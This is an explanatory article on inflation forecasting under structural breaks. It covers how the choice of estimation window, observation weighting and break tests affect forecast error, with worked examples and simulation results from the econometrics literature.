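# Sample length and structural breaks: does older economic data help forecast inflation after a regime change?

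## What a forecaster decides when choosing how much history to use

Most inflation forecasts rest at least partly on a statistical model, a set of equations whose coefficients are estimated from past data. Before estimating the model, the forecaster has to choose where the data begin. A longer history provides more observations, which make the coefficients more precise, but it may also include data from before a structural break, a lasting change in the parameters that govern a series, such as its average or how quickly it settles after a shock. Economists often attribute such breaks in inflation to a change of monetary regime, the rules and aims a central bank follows in setting policy.

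A forecaster in the United States in December 2020 could start the sample in 1960, 1985 or 2012. Monthly consumer prices from 1960 give 732 observations, including the oil shocks and high inflation of the 1970s. Starting in 1985 leaves 432, most of them from the Great Moderation, the period of low and stable inflation and output that began in the mid-1980s. Starting in January 2012, when the Federal Reserve adopted a numerical inflation target, leaves 108. The same model will give a different forecast on each sample, and there is a respectable argument for each starting date. Inoue, Jin and Rossi, in *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, describe a forecaster in 2014 choosing between the last 30 years of data and the last 10.

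### Measuring inflation, and the simplest model of it

Forecasters usually work with the change in a price index P over one month or one quarter, scaled up to a yearly rate. The monthly version is

y(t) = 1200 × [ln P(t) − ln P(t−1)]

so an index that goes from 250.0 to 250.5 in a month has risen at an annual rate of 2.4 percent. For quarterly data the multiplier is 400, as in Stock and Watson, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a survey and comparison of American forecasting models. Annualised monthly figures jump about a good deal. The American one went from 3.4 percent in August 2021 to 11.5 percent in October.

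Headline inflation covers all items, while core inflation leaves out food and energy. Clark and McCracken (2003), in *The Predictive Content of the Output Gap for Inflation*, chose the core consumer price index because policymakers tend to watch it and because it dampens the effect of energy price shocks. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* for its Survey of Professional Forecasters define consumer price inflation from quarterly averages of the index, which can give a different number from comparing one month with another. Anyone comparing two forecasts has to check that they use the same price measure and the same averaging method.

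The simplest model that still does useful work is the first-order autoregression, in which inflation depends on its own last value:

y(t) = a + r·y(t−1) + e(t)

Here a is a constant, e(t) is the new shock, and r measures persistence, or how slowly inflation returns to its average after a shock. As long as r is below 1, inflation has a long-run average m = a/(1−r), where it would stay if no shocks arrived. The forecast made at date T for h periods ahead is m + r^h × [y(T) − m], so it closes a fraction 1−r of the remaining gap each period. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.75, the average is 2 percent, and the forecast falls from current inflation of 6 percent to 5, then 4.25, then about 3.7. With a = 0.2 and r = 0.9, the average is still 2 percent, but the forecast falls more slowly, to about 5.6, then 5.2, then 4.9.

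Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, estimated nearly the same model on American consumer prices over different stretches of history. His version has one extra term for the part of last month's shock that carries over, which directly affects only the first month of the forecast. The table omits this term and starts both forecasts from an illustrative inflation rate of 2 percent.

| Estimation sample | a | r | Long-run average | Forecast, 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
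|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–2020 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 1973–1980 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

After a year the two forecasts are more than three points apart, though the equation and the starting point are the same. The difference comes from the averages. The higher persistence in the 1970s sample, taken alone, actually slows the climb towards 8.3 percent. (Inflation went on to average 6.9 percent in 2021.)

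However, the second row uses only 96 months of data, and its long-run average, 0.83 divided by 0.10, is unreliable. If r were 0.92 instead of 0.90, with a unchanged, the average would be above 10 percent. Small errors in r cause large errors in m when r is close to 1, as it usually is for inflation, and a short sample makes such errors more likely.

Many forecasters avoid the long-run average by fixing r at 1 and modelling the change in inflation. Stock and Watson do this in several of their models, as do Clark and McCracken. A simpler related model, which Atkeson and Ohanian made famous in 2001, predicts that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four. In that model the price rises of the 1970s do not affect a forecast made in 2020, so the dispute over old data largely disappears. The drawback is that the model has no level to which inflation returns.

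### Estimation windows and how to test them

The stretch of past data used to estimate a model is its estimation window. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, set out the common types as different weights in a single formula. For the autoregression above, the forecaster picks a and r to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ w(t) × [y(t) − a − r·y(t−1)]²

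An expanding window, which many papers call recursive, sets every weight w(t) to 1 and grows with each new observation. A rolling window gives weight 1 to a fixed number of the latest observations and 0 to the rest. A post-break window gives weight 1 only to observations after the estimated date of the last break. Weights can also shrink by a constant factor with each period further back, which avoids a hard cut-off.

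Each rule for choosing the estimation window has a drawback. An expanding window that starts in 1960 gives a month in 1974 the same weight as a month in 2019. A ten-year rolling window needs no break date, but it discards useful data in stable periods and keeps some pre-break data for up to ten years after a break. A post-break window excludes data from the old regime if the date is right, but it contains almost no data just after the break, when the forecaster most needs it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some pre-break data can then be better.

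Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, observed that finance researchers tend to use rolling windows, while macroeconomists tend to use all the data they have. Financial and macroeconomic series both show structural change, so the reason may be that financial series are longer, and researchers can discard more data and still have enough to estimate their models.

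More recent work ties the choice to whether inflation is stationary, which in the autoregression means that it keeps returning to a fixed average. In simulations by Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2024), windows of varying length tended to do better than windows of fixed length when inflation switched between stationary and non-stationary, but offered little advantage when it stayed one or the other throughout. Giannellis, Hall and Kouretas (2025), in *Policymaking in periods of structural changes and structural breaks*, took the shocks of the early 2020s to have caused such a switch, and tested whether rolling windows had become sensible again.

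To compare windows, researchers run an out-of-sample test. They pick a past date, called the forecast origin, estimate the model using only data up to that date, and compare its forecast with what happened next. Then they move the origin forward one period and repeat. In a typical example, Clark and McCracken (2003) first estimated their models on 74 quarterly observations ending in 1976 and forecast the first quarter of 1977. They then added that quarter to the sample, estimated again, and continued through the end of 2001, which gave 100 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for each model. The usual score is the mean squared forecast error, the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, or its square root, which is in percentage points. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one error of 4 points adds as much to the total as sixteen errors of 1 point.

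A strict test also uses real-time data, the figures as they stood at the forecast origin. Stevanović, for example, estimated his models on the January 2021 edition of a public database of American monthly series. Using real-time data matters most for economic slack, which can't be observed directly. One of the two slack measures in the 2003 paper compares output with a smooth trend fitted to the whole sample, so its estimate for 1980 depends on output from later years. Clark and McCracken found that a version using only earlier data predicted inflation less well.

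Even a careful test of window length gives results that depend on the regimes in the years it covers. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, plotted American inflation forecasts against outcomes over four decades. Both the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters predicted too little inflation through the 1970s and then too much for two decades after 1980. Errors of opposite sign cancel when averaged over the whole period, so the forecasts look less biased than they were at almost any point within it. Rossi therefore recommends measuring accuracy over shorter periods.

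### What can change in the inflation process

"Inflation behaves differently now" can mean several things, and old data do not suffer equally from all of them. A slightly larger model keeps them apart:

y(t) = a + r·y(t−1) + b·x(t−1) + s·e(t)

Here x is slack in the economy or the price of energy, b is the response of inflation to x, and s is the typical size of the shocks, now that e has a standard size of 1. When x measures slack, the model is a Phillips curve. The average, the persistence, the response and the shock size can each break while the others stay the same.

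A forecaster can easily mistake a change in average inflation for persistence. Suppose inflation hovers around 8 percent for ten years and around 2 percent for the next ten, returning quickly to its level within each decade. A model with one average for all twenty years would put that average near 5 percent. Inflation would then be above average for a decade and below average for a decade, which looks like extreme persistence. Clark and McCracken describe an unsettled debate about this issue. Some studies found that American inflation had remained highly persistent, while Levin and Piger found much lower persistence once they allowed the average to shift.

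A change in the size of shocks need not bias the central forecast, but it makes the stated range around it too wide or too narrow. It also changes how much each period counts in the estimation, so using all the data is itself a choice about weighting. Ordinary least squares estimates of r and b depend most on years in which inflation moved a lot. Stock and Watson note that most of the variation in the American data came from the 1970s and 1980s. Stevanović complains that calm years dominate a sample from 1960 to 2020. Both can be true, because calm years are numerous and pull down the estimated average, while turbulent years have more influence on the slopes.

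How much a break matters also depends on the purpose of the forecast. Clark and McCracken found strong evidence of shifts in the size of shocks, modest evidence of shifts in persistence and very little evidence of shifts in the response to slack, which their tests had the most trouble detecting. Yet in their simulations, only a shift in the response to slack could explain why the Phillips curve fitted the past well but forecast so unevenly against a plain autoregression. Rossi goes further, arguing that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

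The forecaster also has to distinguish a lasting break from a brief extreme shock. In the autoregression, a brief shock is one very large e(t), with a and r unchanged. At the full-sample persistence of 0.86 a month, a six-point jump fades to about one point within a year. A break changes a or r, and its effect does not fade. The two can look identical in the first few months. After a break, the forecaster wants to drop the older data, but after a brief shock the older data are still useful and the forecaster wants to give less weight to the unusual months.

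Stevanović gives an example of the mistake. He ran a time-varying-parameter model, whose coefficients drift as new data arrive, and let the drift begin in January 2020. The brief price falls of that year pulled the coefficients down, and the model's average forecast for 2021 was 1.7 percent, compared with 3.5 percent from the model with fixed coefficients. He also points out that no method that searches past data for breaks can detect one that happens after the forecast origin.

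### A short chronology of monetary regimes

Forecasters have reason to suspect a break at dates when the monetary regime changed. The list below outlines these dates for the advanced economies.

| Period | Regime or episode | What guided policy |
|---|---|---|
| To 1914, with partial returns between the wars | Gold standard | A fixed price of gold in each currency |
| Mid-1940s to early 1970s | Bretton Woods | Fixed exchange rates against a dollar tied to gold |
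| 1970s | Floating rates and high inflation | No firm anchor in most countries, and two oil shocks |
| From 1979 into the 1980s | Volcker disinflation | High interest rates at the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, until inflation fell |
| From 1990 | Inflation targeting | A published numerical goal for inflation |
| From 1999 | The euro | One policy for all members, set by the European Central Bank |

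Even the best-documented of these dates is slightly uncertain. Central Banking's *Inflation targeting* puts New Zealand's adoption of a target, the world's first, in December 1989, when parliament passed the new central bank law. The law took effect in February 1990. The first agreement with a numerical target, 0 to 2 percent, followed in March, according to *Credibility with Flexibility* (Bank of Canada, 2010). Canada came next in February 1991, with targets for *reducing* inflation. That detail matters more to a forecaster than the exact month, because a sample that starts on the day of adoption can include years in which inflation was still falling to its new average.

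Policy regimes also change at different times in different countries. In *Evolving post-World War II UK economic performance*, Benati (2004) lists Britain's regimes as the Bretton Woods years, a floating currency with intermittent price and wage controls, money-supply targets in the early 1980s, a brief spell in Europe's exchange rate mechanism from 1990, an inflation target from October 1992, and an independent Bank of England from May 1997. He objects to an earlier seven-country comparison that split British data at 1984, because no major event in British economic policy occurred then. British data from before inflation targeting therefore cover several regimes, some of which may resemble the present more than others.

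### The Lucas critique

A new regime may change the coefficients because people change their behaviour when policy changes, and relations estimated from their old behaviour may stop holding. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) with several examples, including the Phillips curve.

Suppose output rises half a percent above trend for each percentage point that inflation exceeds firms' expectations, and firms have long expected 2 percent inflation. An economist studying those years would find that inflation consistently equals 2 plus twice the output gap. If the central bank then lets inflation settle at 6 percent and firms come to expect it, output returns to trend and inflation equals 6 plus twice the gap. The old equation's forecasts are now four points too low, although the only change in firms is what they expect. In Lucas's model, the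 slope can change too. When the general price level is more volatile, firms treat less of a rise in their own product's price as a real gain, so output responds less.

The same argument applies to persistence. If workers have seen the central bank let an oil shock cause lasting inflation, they have reason to ask for higher wages after the next shock, and r is high. If they trust the bank to bring inflation back to 2 percent, they have less reason to ask, and r falls.

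Lucas aimed his critique at economists who used their models to judge untried policies. For short-term forecasting he thought the point "of only occasional significance", since people mostly adapt slowly and forecasters keep re-estimating. He noticed that forecasters already behaved as if coefficients drifted. They ignored data from before 1947, even though more data should always help if the coefficients are fixed. They also made what economists now call intercept corrections, adding an amount to a forecast to offset the model's recent errors. But he warned that some policy changes make the coefficients jump, and a forecaster who relies on slow drift will miss those jumps.

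The evidence that regime changes shift simple forecasting equations is weaker than one might expect. Clark and McCracken cite simulations by Rudebusch in which policy changes caused no identifiable shift in a small model containing a Phillips curve. Old data may also be useful because of how central banks respond to inflation. Rossi, drawing on McLeay and Tenreyro, points out that a central bank which tries to eliminate predictable movements in inflation can leave a statistical model with nothing to predict. If the bank cools the economy each time slack disappears, inflation stays near its target and the data show little link between slack and inflation, even where a strong link exists. An estimate of b near zero from the targeting years may therefore reflect good policy, and a forecaster who needs to know what happens when policy reacts too slowly may have to look at years in which it did.

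## The theory of when pre-break data lower forecast error

In the simplest case, quarterly inflation varies around an average that shifted once, by d percentage points, at a date the forecaster knows. The shocks around the average have standard deviation s and are independent from one quarter to the next, so persistence is zero. The data cover n1 quarters before the shift and n2 after it. Nobody can predict next quarter's shock, so the best possible forecast is the new average, and the forecaster only has to estimate it.

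### The trade-off between bias and variance

Suppose the forecaster averages all n2 post-break quarters and the last k pre-break quarters. The estimate will miss the new average for two reasons. The old quarters make up a share k/(k+n2) of the sample and are off by d on average, which biases the estimate by d × k/(k+n2). The shocks also fail to cancel exactly, which adds a variance of s²/(k+n2). The expected squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus the variance:

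E(k) = d² × [k/(k+n2)]² + s²/(k+n2)

The mean squared forecast error is E(k) plus s², the variance of next quarter's own shock, which no choice of sample can reduce.

Raising k increases the bias and lowers the variance. Post-break data alone give E(0) = s²/n2. The full sample gives E(n1), and a little algebra shows that this is smaller when

d² < s² × (1/n1 + 1/n2)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the pre-break and post-break averages. The full sample therefore gives a lower forecast error when the true shift is smaller than one standard error, so the forecaster should sometimes ignore a break that really happened.

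An intermediate window can beat both extremes. Setting the derivative of E(k) to zero gives the best number of pre-break quarters:

k* = s²·n2 / (2·n2·d² − s²)

If the denominator is zero or negative, or if k* exceeds n1, the forecaster should use all the data. One of these conditions holds when d² is less than half its break-even value.

The table shows the calculation for 80 quarters before the break, 20 after it and s = 2, which gives a break-even shift of 0.5 points.

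| Shift d (points) | E, full sample | E, post-break only | E, best window | Old quarters in best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

At d = 0.5, the post-break data alone and the full sample both give a mean squared estimation error of 0.20, and adding about 13 old quarters to the post-break data lowers it to 0.16. The gain is tiny because the unavoidable shock variance is 4, so the root mean squared forecast error falls only from 2.05 points to 2.04. At d = 3, the size of a disinflation, the full sample raises the root mean squared forecast error to 3.13 points. Even a ten-year rolling window, half of it old data, would have a mean squared estimation error of 2.35.

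With five years of post-break data, adding old data lowers the error by at most 0.16, and only if there was no shift. If there was a shift, old data can raise the error without limit. Old data help much more when the break is recent. With only four post-break quarters, the average of those quarters has an error of 1.0, and the full sample is still slightly better at a shift of one point.

### Regressions, and old data with larger shocks

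Most forecasting models have predictors as well as an average. Pesaran and Timmermann extended the argument to regressions in which coefficients and shock sizes can both break. Their main assumption is that the predictors are independent of past, present and future shocks. Under that assumption, including more pre-break data always increases the squared bias, as in the simple case. The best share of pre-break data is larger when the coefficients shifted by less, when there are fewer post-break observations, and when the shocks became larger at the break. With a single predictor, the share is also larger when the predictor varies little compared with the shocks, because the post-break data then contain little information about its coefficient. An earlier paper, *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, had already linked the best window to the model's fit, the size of the break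 and the time since it happened.

The result about shock size matters for inflation because Clark and McCracken found stronger evidence of shifts in shock size than in any coefficient. In the example, if the standard deviation of the old shocks (s1) is raised to 3 while that of the new shocks (s2) stays at 2, the full sample's error at d = 0.5 rises from 0.20 to 0.24, and the full sample no longer ties with post-break data.

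Adding a little noisy old data can make the estimate worse even when adding more would improve it. With s1 = 3 and no shift in the average, adding one old quarter to the 20 new ones makes the estimate very slightly worse, yet adding all 80 cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.08. A single old quarter with full weight makes the estimate worse once its shock variance is about twice the new one, but over many quarters the shocks mostly cancel. A forecaster who extends the window a year at a time and stops at the first deterioration would therefore stop too early.

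If the shocks became larger at the break but the average did not move, Pesaran and Timmermann recommend estimating the coefficients on the full sample, but they base the stated uncertainty around the forecast only on the post-break shocks. A forecaster with sixty years of data and a break ten years ago can therefore reasonably use all sixty years for the central forecast and the last ten for the range around it.

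### Weighting old data instead of cutting it off

Anatolyev and Kitov suggested keeping every observation and letting the weights differ between regimes. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimise the mean squared forecast error. With one break, every quarter within a regime gets the same weight, and the ratio between regimes is

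(weight on a new quarter) / (weight on an old quarter) = (s1² + n1·d²) / s2²

If the average doesn't shift, the ratio is s1²/s2². An old quarter with a larger shock variance is a less reliable measure of the same average, so it should get proportionally less weight. (If the old shocks had the smaller variance, an old quarter would get more weight than a new one.) The n1·d² term accounts for the bias. It includes n1 because the old quarters are all off in the same direction, so averaging them reduces the effect of the shocks but not the bias.

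In the example with s1 = s2 = 2 and d = 0.5, each new quarter gets a weight of 0.03, six times the 0.005 given to each old quarter. The estimation error is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the best window and 0.20 for using either all the data or only the post-break data. At d = 3, the ratio of new to old weights is 181, so the old data have little effect on the forecast. If the old shocks have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 2, the ratio at d = 0.5 rises from 6 to 7.25.

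The same formula limits how much a very long history can help. At d = 0.5, the 80 old quarters get 40 percent of the weight in the estimate. With an infinitely long old regime, that share would rise to 44 percent, and the error would fall only from 0.12 to 0.11. Once the forecaster knows the old average fairly well, learning it more precisely helps little, because the old average still differs from the new one.

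Weighting observations helps most when the break is small and recent. Pesaran and colleagues computed a case with 100 observations and a break five observations before the end. For a shift of half a standard deviation, post-break data alone cut the mean squared forecast error by 3 percent compared with the full sample, the best window by 6 percent and the best weights by 10 percent. For a shift of two standard deviations, all three cut it by 74 percent, so optimizing the window or weights adds almost nothing when the break is large.

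With several breaks, quarters in the most recent regime may not get the highest weight. One of their examples, put into inflation terms with s = 2, has 30 quarters with an average of 1 percent, then 30 with an average of 5, then 40 with the current average of 2. The best weights are about 0.014 for each quarter in the oldest regime, 0.005 in the middle one and 0.011 in the current one. Average inflation was below its current level in the oldest regime and above it in the middle one, and these weights make the two biases almost cancel. The arithmetic is right, but it requires knowing all three averages, and few forecasters would want to defend a forecast that depends on two biases offsetting each other.

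If the average drifts a little every quarter instead of jumping, the best weights decline smoothly with age. For long samples, they are close to those of exponential smoothing, the constant-factor weighting described earlier. With s = 2, a factor of 0.95 is best when the average typically moves by about 0.1 points a quarter. A forecaster who discounts old data at a steady rate therefore assumes gradual drift, and will adjust too slowly after a sudden change of regime.

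### Persistence

An autoregression violates the assumption that predictors are independent of past shocks, since this quarter's inflation shock becomes part of next quarter's predictor. Pesaran and Timmermann studied this case, mostly by simulation, in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (2003). They found that the best window depends on the direction of the break as well as its size.

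Least squares tends to underestimate persistence in short samples. When true persistence is 0.9, an autoregression estimated on 20 observations gives 0.70 on average. If persistence has just fallen, say from 0.9 to 0.6, including old data offsets this error by pushing the estimate upwards. With 20 post-break observations alone, the average estimate is about 0.48. Adding five old observations raises it to 0.60, almost exactly the true value. Pre-break data can then reduce both bias and variance, so at first there is no trade-off between them.

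When persistence has risen, old data push the estimate in the wrong direction. In a simulated rise from 0.3 to 0.9, with shocks of standard deviation 1 and 20 post-break observations, the root mean squared forecast error was 1.070 without old data, 1.065 with five old observations and 1.216 with 100. The direction of the change therefore matters in the dispute over using data from before inflation targeting. Including some older data does relatively little harm if credible targets lowered persistence, but more if a regime has become less credible and persistence has risen.

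Breaks in the average look much less harmful in these simulations than in the simple theory. When persistence was 0.9 and the average fell by one standard deviation of the shocks, adding 100 old observations to 20 new ones lowered the root mean squared forecast error from 1.079 to 1.014. Pesaran and Timmermann concluded that an expanding window is hard to beat for breaks of this size. Without persistence, the same shift would have made the full sample far worse.

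Much of the difference comes from the forecast horizon. A forecast one period ahead moves a tenth of the way towards the estimated average, so an error of one point in the average changes the forecast by 0.1 points. Twelve periods ahead, the forecast has moved 72 percent of the way, and the same error changes it by 0.72 points. The result therefore supports using old data to forecast next quarter's inflation, but it provides little evidence about forecasts two or three years ahead, where central banks' targets matter most.

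Persistence also makes old data more useful at long horizons, for a different reason. When inflation returns slowly to its average, neighbouring quarters repeat much of the same information, so 20 quarters give an imprecise estimate of that average. The earlier example had 80 quarters before the break and 20 after. If persistence is 0.75 and the overall standard deviation of inflation around its average stays at 2, the break-even shift rises from 0.5 points to about 1.2 for a forecast so far ahead that it equals the estimated average. A three-point disinflation is far above this, so it still makes sense to drop data from a very different regime. For shifts of around one point, a forecaster using the simple formula would drop data that are still useful.

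Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, found similar patterns in models of several variables that drift over time but keep a stable relation to each other. In one simulation with ten post-break observations, adding five pre-break observations made the forecasts worse than adding none, but adding 20 or more made them better, and the longest window was best. With 100 post-break observations, adding three pre-break observations was best.

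### Testing whether a break matters for forecasting

A standard break test starts from the hypothesis that nothing changed, and rejects it if the data before and after differ by more than chance would explain. A forecaster has a different concern. As the derivation shows, a shift can be real and still too small to justify dropping the old data. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, therefore built a test around the break-even point. Their measure of a break's size is

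ζ = d² / [s² × (1/n1 + 1/n2)]

which is the squared shift divided by its break-even value. At ζ = 1, the full sample and the post-break sample forecast equally well.

The forecaster can't observe ζ, but can compute a statistic W by replacing d with the estimated gap between the two averages and s with its estimate. W is the ordinary statistic for a difference between averages, and it can test both hypotheses with different thresholds. At the 5 percent level, W has to exceed 3.84 to reject "no change" and 7.00 to reject "the change is only just large enough to matter". In the running example, where the standard error of the gap is 0.5, the required gap rises from 0.98 points to 1.32. A forecaster who finds a gap of 1.1 points has good evidence that the average changed, but not enough at that level that dropping the old data will help.

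When the model includes predictors, the test uses their values at the forecast origin. Suppose the response of inflation to slack has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The old and new coefficients give the same forecast if slack is now zero, but their forecasts differ by 1.2 percentage points if slack is 3. The right sample can therefore change from one quarter to the next without a new break, which standard break tests don't allow for.

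The threshold rises further when the date of the break is unknown, because errors in the date make the post-break forecast worse. If the break came 15 percent of the way through the sample, the shift has to reach about 3.0 standard errors before the post-break sample forecasts as well as the full one. The threshold falls to 1.95 for a break halfway through and 1.2 for one at 85 percent. When a break comes late, the estimated date tends to be too early, which leaves a few old observations in the sample that often improve the forecast. The estimated date of an early break tends to be too late, so the forecaster discards good post-break data.

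In the example, where the break comes 80 percent of the way through the sample, the break-even shift rises from 0.5 to about 0.65 points. At the 5 percent level, the forecaster now needs an estimated gap of about 1.8 points to prefer the post-break sample, compared with 1.5 under Andrews's (1993) standard test for a break at an unknown date.

The test's 5 percent threshold makes the full sample the default unless there is strong evidence against it, but a forecaster who just wants the lowest expected error has no obvious reason to favour either sample. With a known break date and an estimated gap of 0.9 points, W is about 3.2. Sampling error inflates W by 1 on average, so the best guess for ζ is about 2.2. The shift is probably large enough to matter, but the test would keep the old data.

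A forecaster can combine the two forecasts instead of choosing one. Boot and Pick show that the optimal weights of Pesaran and colleagues are equivalent to giving the full-sample forecast a weight of 1/(1+ζ) and the post-break forecast the rest. At ζ = 1 the two forecasts get equal weight, and in the example, combining them reduces the estimation error from 0.20 each to 0.12. However, the forecaster has to replace ζ with W, which puts too much weight on the post-break forecast when the break date is uncertain.

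Boot and Pick applied the test to 130 monthly American economic series from 1960 to 2015, using ten-year rolling windows and looking for a break in the constant of an autoregression. With one lag, Andrews's test detected a break in 22 percent of the windows, and Boot and Pick's detected one that mattered for forecasting in 10 percent. With six lags, the figures were 11 and 4 percent. Price series showed hardly any breaks that mattered. Boot and Pick's *Online appendix* (2019) repeats the exercise with twenty-year windows. There, choosing the sample by their test instead of Andrews's lowered the mean squared forecast error for price series by 12 percent with one lag and 6 percent with six.

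This finding supports ignoring breaks when forecasting inflation less strongly than it appears to, because the database's recommended treatment for most of its price indexes is to model the monthly change in inflation rather than inflation itself. A lasting fall in average inflation then appears as one unusual month, and the model's constant stays near zero before and after it. Such models have no long-run average of inflation that could break, so the finding gives little support for ignoring breaks in models that do have one.

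### What the forecaster has to know

All the formulas for the best window or the best weights require the date and size of the break. The date matters more. Pesaran and colleagues show that the effect of uncertainty about the date on the best weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample length, while the effect of uncertainty about the size of a shift in the coefficients shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to the square of the length. This is one reason researchers have looked for practical rules that need neither the date nor the size.

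Assuming that the size of the break is known is also slightly paradoxical, because a forecaster who knew that average inflation had fallen by exactly 3 points would have no reason to drop the old data or give them less weight. The forecaster would subtract 3 from inflation in every old quarter and use all 100 quarters, for an estimation error of 0.04. The size of the shift would have to come from another source, because subtracting a gap estimated from the same data just reproduces the post-break average.

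An inflation target is one possible source of information about average inflation after a break. In the example with independent shocks, a forecaster who sets the long-run average equal to the target does better than one who estimates it from 20 quarters of post-break data, provided the true average is within about 0.45 points of the target. The margin is wider when inflation is persistent. The target is an alternative to pre-break data that the window formulas leave out, but its usefulness depends on the central bank hitting it on average.

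The theory also assumes that the break has already happened and that the new regime lasts through the forecast period. Pesaran and Timmermann state this assumption and note that, otherwise, the best forecast must account for the values the coefficients might take after the next break.

With several breaks, early data may also be more useful than later data if the coefficients move back towards their earlier values, as Pesaran and Timmermann point out. Suppose the post-break average is 2 percent and there is a 10 percent chance that inflation returns next quarter to an earlier regime with an average of 5 percent. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 2.3 percent. A sample that starts after the break contains no information about the earlier average or the chance of returning to it.

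## Simulation tests of rules for choosing the sample

Econometricians have proposed several rules for choosing the sample without knowing the date or size of the break, and they usually test them by simulation. They write down an equation with a break at a chosen date, generate thousands of artificial series from it, apply each rule to every series and compare the rules' average forecast errors.

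Each country has only one inflation history, with a few breaks at disputed dates, so a rule can easily look best by luck. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true break and can repeat the test until luck averages out. The researcher can also work out how well a forecaster who knew the break date would have done. However, a simulation can't show whether actual inflation breaks in the simulated way. A rule that copes well with one clean jump may do badly if inflation drifts for years or returns to an old regime.

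### How the rules work

The best-known rule is to test for breaks and keep only the data after the last one. Most of the studies below use a test by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, which fits separate coefficients before and after each candidate date and adds a break only if the fit improves enough. The forecaster has to choose how much improvement to require and the minimum time between breaks.

Cross-validation picks the window that would have forecast best recently. With 100 quarters of data, Pesaran and Timmermann set aside the last 25 as a trial period. They estimate the model on quarters 1 to 75 and forecast quarter 76, then add that quarter and forecast the next one, until they reach quarter 100. They do the same for samples that start in quarter 2, quarter 3 and so on, and choose the starting date with the lowest mean squared forecast error over the trial period. Each estimate needs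 at least 10 quarters, so the latest starting date is quarter 65. If the break came in quarter 75, every sample includes about ten or more quarters from before the break.

Averaging over windows avoids having to choose a single starting date. The forecaster uses the same model to make one forecast for each possible starting date, then takes the plain average. Recent observations are in every window and old ones in only a few, so an observation's weight declines with age. Suppose the windows range from 10 to 100 quarters and each forecast is just average past inflation. Each of the latest ten quarters then gets 2.6 percent of the total weight, the fiftieth most recent gets 0.8 percent and the oldest gets 0.01 percent.

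With exponential discounting, the forecaster sets the decline directly. An observation from j quarters before the latest one gets the weight

w(j) = (1−γ) × γ^j / (1−γ^T)

where T is the number of observations and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In a long sample, the discounted average of independent observations has a variance of s² × (1−γ)/(1+γ). A plain average of n observations has a variance of s²/n, so discounting is as precise as a plain average of (1+γ)/(1−γ) observations. With γ = 0.95, this effective sample size is 39. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, point out that the variance never disappears, however long the sample. At this discount factor, a century of quarterly data gives hardly more precision than 25 years.

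Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, designed their rule for coefficients that drift smoothly. They first run the Bai–Perron test and use the whole sample if it finds no change. Otherwise, they run a regression in which each coefficient follows a straight line over time, using cross-validation to decide how much data to include, and take the end of each line as an estimate of today's coefficient. They then choose the rolling window whose forecast is closest to the one based on these estimates. When coefficients drift smoothly, the best window length grows with the two-thirds power of the sample length, so with eight times as much data, the best window is only four times as long.

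Using the straight-line forecast itself may greatly increase the error when coefficients are constant. In simulations of a model with a predictor and constant coefficients, a similar trend regression raised the root mean squared forecast error by 21 percent relative to the full sample, while the window rule raised it by only 1 percent. When a coefficient followed a straight line, the trend regression lowered the error by 46 percent and the window rule lowered it by 41 percent.

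### Breaks in persistence, slopes and shock size

Pesaran and Timmermann generated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of break. The variable they forecast depends on its own last value, with a coefficient of 0.9, and on a second persistent variable, with a coefficient of 1. The table shows their results for 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Mean squared forecast errors are scaled so that the full sample's is 1, and lower numbers are better.

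| Change at the break | Post-break data, true date known | Test and keep what follows | Cross-validation, no test | Averaging over windows, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Response to predictor rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
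| Response to predictor rises from 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shocks become four times as large | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Testing for a break works best when the break is large enough to detect. For the smaller change in the response, averaging over windows works better, because the test often misses the break or puts it in the wrong place. If only the size of the shocks changes, the full sample beats every rule in the table, as the theory predicts.

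The estimated break date tends to be too early. For the larger change in the response, it averaged 62 instead of 75, so the forecaster accidentally kept some data from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest that this helped, since old data are most useful soon after a break. But forecasts that used the true date were still better, which doesn't really support their suggestion.

Another rule puts the estimated date and size of the break into the theoretical formula for the best window. For the smaller fall in persistence, this gave an error of 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.65 from dropping the old data, because errors in estimating the break outweighed the gain from the formula. With 200 observations, 50 of them after the break, testing for a break gave an error of 0.50, almost as low as the 0.48 from knowing the date.

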